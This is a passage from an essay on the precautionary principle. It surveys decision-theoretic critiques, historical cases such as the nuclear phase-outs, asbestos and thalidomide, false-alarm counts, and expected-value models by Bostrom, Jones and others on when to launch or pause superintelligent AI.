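If each exposure carries an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 1% after 10 exposures, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. However small the chance per exposure, ruin becomes nearly certain with enough exposures. Taleb and his co-authors concluded that no benefit justifies repeatedly taking even a small risk of ruining everyone.

The rule proposed by Taleb and his co-authors does not stop anyone from crossing the street, because one person's death does not end humanity. They also left nuclear power to ordinary risk management because they considered the damage from an accident local. They applied the rule to genetically modified crops, which they feared could spread harm through the whole food system. Many biologists dispute this, since plant breeders have been altering crops for thousands of years. Taleb and his co-authors replied that traditional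 breeding proceeds slowly and its failures stay local.

In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines stopped field trials of a genetically modified aubergine. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* says this was the first time a court had used the precautionary principle as a decisive reason to act against such crops. Some scientists called the ruling anti-science, while its defenders cited recent work on the principle. The court reversed the ruling in July 2016 because the trials had already finished.

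The formula is correct, but the conclusion that ruin is certain assumes that *p* stays constant. If the risk starts at 1% and a society learns enough from each exposure to halve it for the next, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%. Such learning is plausible when there are near misses to study, and harder when the first serious failure would itself cause ruin.

Doing nothing can also mean repeated exposure to a risk of ruin. Suppose that humanity already faces a 0.1% risk of ruin each year, and that a new technology would halve that annual risk but carry a one-time 1% risk of ruin when first used. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 9.5% without the technology and 5.8% with it. A rule against ever increasing the risk of ruin, even briefly, would exclude the technology, although it is the safer option. These invented figures show that the formula can support taking a risk as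 well as refusing one.

### Ignoring small differences in risk

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs, because otherwise the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, even if they know of warnings that it could end in catastrophe. To allow such trade-offs, a precautionary rule might ignore small differences in catastrophic risk, or ignore risks below some threshold. He proves that each approach has an unwelcome consequence.

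In the 2006 paper *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a requirement meant to be weak enough for every advocate of precaution to accept: if two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely, people should prefer the other, provided that the chances are not negligible. He proved that this requirement contradicts the combination of a principle about trade-offs, a rule against preferring an act that never turns out better, and the requirement that preferences form a consistent ranking.

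Stefánsson reached a contradiction from fewer and weaker assumptions. Apart from the precautionary requirement, he needs only transitivity (anyone who prefers C to B and B to A should also prefer C to A), a weak trade-off principle, and the technical assumption that a catastrophe can become likely enough for precaution to apply. The trade-off principle is that a large enough chance of ordinary benefits can make up for at least some small increase in the risk of catastrophe. None of these assumptions requires exact probabilities.

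Suppose a regulator is deciding how much of a pesticide farmers may use. If two options differ in catastrophic risk by less than half a percentage point, she ignores the difference and chooses the one with the larger harvest. If they differ by more, she chooses the safer one.

| Permitted amount | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0% | 10 |
| Medium | 1.4% | 20 |
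| High | 1.8% | 30 |

She prefers medium to low, because the risks differ by only 0.4 points and the harvest is better. She prefers high to medium for the same reason. But the risks of low and high differ by 0.8 points, so she prefers low to high. Whichever amount she picks, she prefers another. She would pay a little to move from low to medium, a little more to move to high, and then pay again to return to low.

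Stefánsson's proof has the same structure. He starts with any option that could lead to catastrophe and makes the catastrophe slightly more likely, adding a benefit that makes up for the increase. He repeats this until the small increases add up to one that the precautionary requirement forbids. By transitivity, the last option is at least as good as the first, but the precautionary requirement implies that it is worse.

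The regulator could avoid the circle by comparing every option with the safest one available. That would rule out the high dose, and she would choose the medium dose. But if the manufacturer withdrew the low dose, which she was not going to choose, the medium dose would become the safest option, and she would become less cautious and switch to the high dose.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

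A fixed limit avoids the circle. Suppose the regulator accepts any risk of catastrophe up to 1% and always prefers an option below the limit to one above it. She has to choose pesticides for two crops. For each crop, the new pesticide gives a much better harvest than the old one.

| | Wheat | Rice | Both crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pesticide | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| New pesticide | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

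For wheat, both risks are below the limit, so she chooses the new pesticide for its harvest. She does the same for rice. But the combined risk of using the new pesticide on both crops is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, which is over the limit. Considering the crops together, she has to prefer the old pesticide for both.

She has violated what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the principle that if one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts do not affect one another, it should be at least as good as a whole. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year. The condition that the parts do not affect one another is needed because a person may reasonably want a few drinks on any given evening but not on every evening of the year, since drinking has cumulative effects on health. In the pesticide example,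 however, neither chemical makes the other more dangerous.

In practice, this regulator can't safely approve pesticides one at a time. To be sure of staying within her limit, she would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit. Stefánsson proves that rules that ignore small differences also have this defect.

The regulator's second thoughts about the two crops seem reasonable to me only because risks add up, which is also what made the series of 77 projects in the worked example so dangerous. Her mistake was to apply the full limit to each crop separately. She could instead set one limit for all pesticides together and give each a share of it, but she would have to guess how many more will come. Stefánsson doubts that a limit that keeps changing in this way could guide decisions in practice without being arbitrary.

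### Replies to the proofs

Steel objected to Peterson's trade-off principle, which requires that some benefit exactly balance an increase in the risk of catastrophe. If people can only rank outcomes as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for each as strong, some, minimal or merely possible, they cannot say exactly how much extra evidence of an excellent outcome makes up for slightly more evidence of a catastrophic one. The objection is fair, but Stefánsson's version avoids it by requiring only a benefit that is at least large enough, which people can often recognise without measuring it.

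In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects the trade-offs, arguing that the reason for singling out catastrophes is that even enormous benefits cannot make up for them. Anyone who accepts this has already rejected Peterson's principle about trade-offs, so it is unsurprising that the two contradict each other.

This reply also works against both of Stefánsson's results, but it has a serious drawback. A government that accepts no trade-offs must refuse any benefit, however large, that raises the chance of catastrophe by more than a negligible amount. Steel notes that defenders of the principle often dismiss absolutist readings of it as unfair distortions. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the proofs to show which parts of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must give up.

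Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's requirement misrepresents precaution, because it compares only the most likely route to catastrophe for each act. He imagines two ways of repairing a leaking nuclear power plant. Suppose that one repair kills the team in any of five situations, each with a probability of 8%, and the other kills them in a single situation with a probability of 20%. Peterson's requirement favours the first repair because 8% is less than 20%, but any sensible form of precaution would favour the second, because the first has a 40% chance in total of killing the team.

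Stefánsson answers that the five situations lead to the same result, so decision theorists would normally treat them as one. He accepts that examples with several different catastrophes could still cause problems, so he applies the requirement only where each option has a single possible catastrophe. A general principle is false if it leads to bad choices in simple cases like these. The pesticide examples have only one catastrophe per option or crop, so a regulator cannot use the leaking plant example to answer either of them.

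Defenders could instead give up the cutoffs. Sunstein's insurance margin gives every increase in risk, however small, a large but finite weight, so it never ignores an increase of 0.4 points while counting one of 0.8, and it satisfies transitivity. But it needs at least rough probabilities, and Stefánsson suspects that many advocates of precaution would find it too close to ordinary expected-value reasoning. I think this closeness is more a reason to doubt that the two approaches should be far apart than a reason to keep the cutoffs.

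Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's proof assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes, while many advocates consider precaution most important when they can't. For example, nobody who approved CFCs had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. Stefánsson agrees that his proofs do not cover such cases, but replied in 2018 that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for them, precautionary or otherwise.

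### Dangers that nobody has listed

Standard decision theory sorts scenarios into possible and impossible ones and ignores the impossible ones. In November 2026, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski published a way to include dangers that this sorting can leave out. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, they give each scenario a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs among the possibilities. These degrees do not have to add up to 1, so a decision-maker can take one scenario more seriously without taking the others less seriously. Dominitz and Manski also add a residual scenario for everything that nobody has thought of.

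Decision-makers can't know how well each option would do in the residual scenario, but they may be willing to set limits on the difference between the options. Precaution then becomes the assumption that the established option is safe, that the new one is open to unpleasant surprises, and that the new one does worse in the residual scenario by at least some minimum and at most some maximum.

Suppose that a new pesticide is better than the old one by 60 units in one known scenario and worse by 30 in another. Both scenarios have full membership, so the new pesticide leads by 30 across the two. The residual scenario has a membership of 0.2, and the regulator assumes that the new pesticide would do worse there by between 100 and 500 units, which is a weighted loss of between 20 and 100. The regulator can't choose by adding up the weighted results, because the loss could be smaller or larger than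 the lead of 30. If the minimum loss were 200 units, the weighted loss would be at least 40, and the regulator should keep the old pesticide.

Dominitz and Manski also consider minimax regret, a rule that selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. The old pesticide could fall short by at most 60 and the new one by at most 100 (0.2 × 500), so this rule favours the old one even with the original limits.

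The model shows exactly what a precautionary argument has to assume, and it can account for dangers that nobody has listed. But its answer depends on numbers that nobody can check, and the important assumption is that the new option has the worse surprises. In climate policy, Dominitz and Manski suggest that aggressive emissions cuts may be the safe option and that gradual cuts may carry the unpleasant surprises. Deutsch would assume that giving up research has worse surprises than continuing it. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask decision-makers for their degrees of membership, to find out whether people can supply and would use them.

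## What precaution has cost and what it has saved

People who argue for precaution usually assume that new technologies bring worse surprises than established ones. Past cases provide some evidence about this. Critics of precaution point to people who died because governments closed nuclear power stations, while defenders point to asbestos and other products that stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings.

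### Two nuclear shutdowns

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Within 14 months the country had taken all its reactors out of service. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, examines how the higher electricity prices affected people's health. The economists compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts because some had relied more on nuclear power than others. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28% of the population. They compared this with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the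 accident itself.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Hardly any of the 1,232 died of radiation. Most were old or ill and died during the evacuation or its aftermath, so the figures largely compare the deaths from one precaution with the deaths from another. Closing the remaining reactors also couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. If another accident would have killed about as many people, the closures saved lives on balance over those four years only if they prevented at least one. That seems unlikely, although in 2011 nobody knew whether other reactors had the same weaknesses. That uncertainty was a good reason to close them for inspection, but a much weaker reason to keep them closed for years. Neidell and colleagues dropped the precautionary principle from the study's title when they published it in a journal in 2021.

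Their estimate covers the effect of prices but not deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel. The German government closed eight of its 17 reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power station data and machine learning to estimate the effects of the closures. Coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the closures cost society an estimated €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

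In their 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per life. Using a lower value would reduce the estimated cost but not the number of deaths.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would together have had about a 0.14% chance of such an accident each year. For the closures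 to break even, an accident would have to cost between €2 trillion and €6 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at roughly €180 billion.

In both countries, the harm came from what people did instead of using nuclear power, so neither study is evidence against closing reactors when something cleaner is ready to replace them. German officials could have foreseen the harm, because the dangers of coal smoke were well known.

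### Warnings that people ignored

The best-known collection of evidence for precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Its case studies examine when the first credible warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it. The cases include leaded petrol, mad cow disease and DES, a drug once given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters.

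Asbestos is one of the worst cases of delayed precaution. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 report from the European Environment Agency, cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people and saved some €19 billion. In 1965 scientists had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but had not proved it. Acting on that suspicion would have been much better than waiting for proof.

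The benefits of a precaution are easiest to see when one country takes it and others don't. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Around 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate, and the United States had only 17 known cases. Her main worry was nerve damage in adults, but her insistence on evidence also protected people from a danger she had not identified.

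### Counting the false alarms

A collection of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are wrong. For the 2001 volume, the editors therefore invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists could later say with "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

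| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
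| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They certainly show that some critics were careless, since those critics cited acid rain, global warming and the ozone layer as examples of overreaction.

But four in 88 is not an error rate, because the total includes 11 alarms on which regulators never acted, and those can't be cases of over-regulation. In 64 cases, the question was whether a suspected risk was real. It was real in 28, a false alarm in four and undecided in 32. If regulators acted in all 64, between 6% and 56% would be false alarms, depending on how the undecided cases turn out. Some may already have been decided. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones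 and brain cancer.

A rule can also do more harm than good when the risk it addresses is real. Reactor accidents do happen, so the German nuclear phase-out would not be a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, however many people died from coal smoke. They classified the American halt in building nuclear power stations as a case where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and one of their reasons was that nuclear electricity was expensive. Expense is a good reason for a company not to build a reactor, but it is not evidence that reactors are dangerous.

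Hansen and Tickner treat trade-offs between risks as a separate problem from over-regulation, but these trade-offs are the main complaint of critics such as Sunstein. The regulation of nitrites in bacon is an encouraging example. Nitrites can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban would have exchanged one danger for another. In 1978 American officials instead lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a chemical that blocks the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens.

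### A false alarm can be a good decision

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution". The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

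The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar pandemic entirely, the $135 million was worth spending on financial grounds alone at any probability above about 3.5%. Officials who always acted on a 5% chance would be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still save more than they spent. In this case, though, it would have been better to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. One adviser suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it.

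When a precaution is a small burden compared with the disaster it might prevent, good decisions produce many false alarms. If genuine false alarms are as rare as Hansen and Tickner think, regulators may be waiting too long to act. Hansen and Tickner also suggest this, arguing that regulators have missed real dangers by concentrating on avoiding needless rules.

The claim that officials can quickly catch over-regulation is less convincing. American law required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 until 2000. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, and it approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s.

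### Cases that nobody can count

Both sides' lists are selective. The *Late lessons* editors mostly chose ignored warnings that proved correct, and a few critics of regulation supplied most of the 88 alleged false alarms. The European Environment Agency also has a position to defend. Its *More or less precaution?*, the closing discussion of the 2013 volume, attributes opposition to the precautionary principle largely to "vested interests" and to scientists who demand too much evidence. A fairer test would follow every warning that experts had made by some date, say 1970, to see what happened.

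Even that test would miss a lot, because a disaster that a regulator prevents may leave no evidence that it would have happened. Americans know what Kelsey spared them only because other countries approved thalidomide. If none had, her refusal might now be counted as a needless delay to a useful medicine.

The benefits of inventions that nobody made are just as hard to count. A commentator at Econlib (2007) argues that prevented progress is as much a loss as the losses people can see. Economists can estimate the loss in the rare case of food irradiation because the technique already existed. The US Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating 10% of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year. If officials had stopped the research in the 1950s, there would be no such estimate. There is no reason to expect the lost benefits and the prevented disasters to cancel out.

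### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky, who had developed the cultural theory of risk with Douglas, thought that lists of past harms miss how societies become safer. Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, his *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) defended learning from mistakes against the demand for guarantees of safety in advance. He argued that first models are rarely reliable, that engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong, and that the steam engine would never have passed a test that allowed no errors. Proving a technology harmless is also very expensive, in his view, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, and the money spent on this is not available for dealing with dangers nobody predicted.

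Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or preventing dangers, with resilience, or building the capacity to recover from them. According to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. For everything else he wanted more resilience. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. In a market, for example, some firms fail and others learn from their failures.

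Wildavsky's main evidence was that life had become safer even as new hazards kept appearing. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky added that people in rich countries with advanced technology live much longer than people in poor ones. This is true, but rich countries also regulate more. Short objects that societies owe much of their improved health to public monitoring, which Wildavsky's preferred policies might not have provided. The history of American steamboats supports this objection. Exploding boilers killed many passengers. Engineers and legislators both learned from the errors, and deaths fell after Congress introduced stricter inspections in 1852.

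Short also objects on grounds of fairness. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms for society as a whole, but the people who gain from an experiment are often not the people it injures. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, make the same point about fossil fuel companies, which collect the profits without bearing the full cost of the pollution. These companies therefore prefer to act first and fix problems later.

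### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More turned the case for experiment into a rival to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting organised by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group. More puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, the reverse of the precautionary principle's Wingspread version. More's rule requires them to count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as its direct effects, and to treat natural and technological dangers on the same basis. It allows restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and says they should be proportionate to the harm. Decision-makers should also set a date to revisit the question.

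Counting lost benefits is better than ignoring them, and it would have helped in Germany. More's reversal of the burden of proof is harder to defend. If nobody can establish how dangerous an unprecedented technology is, whoever bears the burden will lose, so reversing it only changes which side loses.

More's rules also conflict when the harm is uncertain but permanent. He gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones and immediate threats priority over distant ones, which would rank a possible extinction near the bottom. But he also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and asks for the measure with the highest expected value, which could rank extinction at the top. In the worked example, a 2% chance of catastrophe made the project a bad bet, but someone following More would first have to decide whether 2% is "significant".

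More has since applied this argument to AI, writing that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and so reduces learning. *The rise of AI* (dw2blog, 2023) replies that people who fear an AI catastrophe don't necessarily want to stop all development of advanced AI, and that many hope to steer it. This is true of some of them, but Yudkowsky and Soares do want a halt.

### When nobody survives the first error

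Trial and error works only if some people survive the error and notice it in time to stop. People did not notice the harm from asbestos in time, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres. By the time doctors could count the victims, employers had exposed millions more workers.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is glad that physicists were wrong about the yield of Castle Bravo rather than about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo error killed people, but bomb designers learned from it. Nobody could have corrected a mistake about the atmosphere.

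Wildavsky recognized this problem. In his 1979 letter he wanted to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils, and Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His rule of sacrifice implies the same thing, because the parts can take risks for the sake of the whole only if the whole survives. But this conflicts with his advice to prefer resilience whenever a danger is hard to predict. The risk of extinction from a new technology is very hard to predict, and resilience is useless after extinction. I think the exception for unrecoverable dangers must take priority here, since the only reason to prefer resilience was that people could recover.

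The evidence from chemicals, medicines and power stations therefore applies only partly to larger dangers, though its lessons about institutions probably do apply. Manufacturers have disputed warnings about profitable products for decades, and officials have waited for proof. A company warned that its product could cause extinction would have similar incentives, though its managers' own lives would also be at stake. The nuclear closures show that anyone judging a restriction has to ask what people will do instead, including when the restriction is meant to prevent extinction.

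The proportion of false alarms does not carry over to extinction risks. Whether a pesticide causes cancer has almost no bearing on whether an engineered virus or an AI system could kill everyone. A list of past extinction warnings would not help much either. Every warning on it would be false or still undecided, because nobody would be alive to compile the list if one had come true.

Past cases are a better guide to the harms of needless caution, and societies can usually recover from those harms. Japan, for example, began restarting its reactors in 2015. But reversing a policy can't bring back people who died while it was in force, and the same would be true of patients who died waiting for a treatment delayed by a pause in AI research. A restriction meant to prevent extinction can be justified even if it leads to such deaths, but policymakers should still count them when deciding whether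 to impose it.

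## Weighing survival against benefit by expected value

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest recent attempt to count the people who would die while the world waited for safer AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might find cures for ageing and most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a patient with heart disease, who might die during the operation but will die without it.

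He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice, he counts people alive today.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that superintelligence could bring medicine that keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

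Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, 60 replaces 1,400 and the limit drops to 33%. The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life became twice as good as well as 20 years longer, the limit would be 67%.

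This is the break-even rule from the worked example, where the loss was 100 times the gain and the limit was about 1%. Here the gain of 1,360 years is 34 times the loss of 40 years. The limit is so high because Bostrom counts only the 40 years that each person alive would lose to extinction.

Bostrom warns readers not to treat 97% as an acceptable risk, since the calculation leaves out a great deal. His later models add two refinements that favor more caution. The first is a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. The second is diminishing value, which means that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Drawing on health economics studies, he assumes that a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much.

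| Life expectancy after success | Other assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing value | 61% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 60 years | 3% discount rate | 15% |

Bostrom gives the 97% and 33% figures, and the others follow from his formulas. The discount rate makes a bigger difference than diminishing value. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50%, as Shapira does, should launch if all years count equally, but not if each year is worth 3% less than the one before. However, 3% is high for a rate that represents only a preference for having good things sooner, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying before the benefits arrive.

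### When waiting is worthwhile

A developer could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of annihilation from launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

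Waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more lives by reducing the risk than it loses through deaths during the delay. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's wait lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the wait also loses about two points. Because the gain and the loss are almost equal, the best delay is only eight months.

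| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these delays are short. The longest occur when safety research is slow but still useful, because fast research is soon done and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. So even at a risk of 50%, news that safety research had almost stalled would be a reason to launch immediately. This result depends on preferring an even chance of death or 1,400 years of life to a normal lifespan. With a 3% discount rate, the recommended delay in the same case rises from zero to 29 years.

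Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to give people an average of 40 more years of life. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Real death rates start low and rise as people age, so most of the deaths that Bostrom wants to prevent are decades away. With a rate of 0.9%, a reasonable figure for the next ten years, the best delay in the 20% example rises from eight months to nearly ten years. The correction matters less when people are impatient for a better life. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, it changes the recommendation from no delay to a delay of about two years.

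### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop a superintelligent system from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their work.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. Research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists, then 70% a year for about four months, 25% over the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready, by which time the risk has fallen to about 20%.

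If the developer could also speed up the first stage, the best choice in the model is to skip those five years and launch 1.3 years from now, at a risk of about 26%. The model justifies the extra six percentage points of risk because about 12% of people alive today would die during the five years. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The recommendation to hurry depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system, there would be less reason to rush towards it. The recommendation also depends on the death rate. At today's rates, about 4% of people would die in five years, so the argument against waiting that long would depend mainly on impatience.

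A developer who hurries must also be able to stop. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on precautions. But he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals or governments to cooperate. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret or military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. In another model, the length of the pause depends on the results of safety tests.

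The best pause would be longer if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. If the system exists today, the risk is 95%, and medicine reduces the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 24.7. One reader who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but that progress on it has been slow.

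### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones reached much more cautious conclusions from a model in which AI makes people richer without extending their lives. In the model, a society can run powerful AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption (what people spend on themselves) grows by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Both the growth and the danger end when the AI stops.

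Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year increases consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as

10% > 1% × *v*

or *v* is below 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 today, so the society should start. But *v* rises as people get richer, because being alive becomes more valuable in comparison with buying more things. At some point it reaches 10 and the society should stop.

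The stopping point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, but many think later doublings add less.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 | 33% |
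| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A small change in an assumption about the value of money therefore determines whether a society takes a one-in-three chance of extinction or stops after a few years. The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the limit on *v* would be 5, and the society should never switch the AI on.

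People are much more willing to take the risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, that AI would halve this rate, and that people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of a life would rise by a third, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% even if AI made nobody richer. Extra years can still be valuable to very rich people, who may have little use for more money. Bostrom's limits are so much higher than the 4% and 2% in the table largely because most of the benefit in his model is extra life, and he assumes that extra years lose their value slowly.

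In Jones's model, society can only run the AI or stop it. Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added growth without AI and the option of pausing AI to make it safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had made the model return the best choice among similar options instead of the best overall. After the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Models like these can look more reliable than they are, and few readers check the code.

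Jones has also asked how much society should pay to reduce the danger. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% chance of death is worth more than $100,000 to each person, which exceeds the country's annual output per person. If a society could buy safety at anything near that price, it should spend heavily on safety before it considers giving up the technology.

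### Spreading a technology slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study how quickly businesses should adopt a powerful technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the technology is, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology. Adoption should therefore be slow at first and speed up as confidence grows. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage a disaster would do to others.

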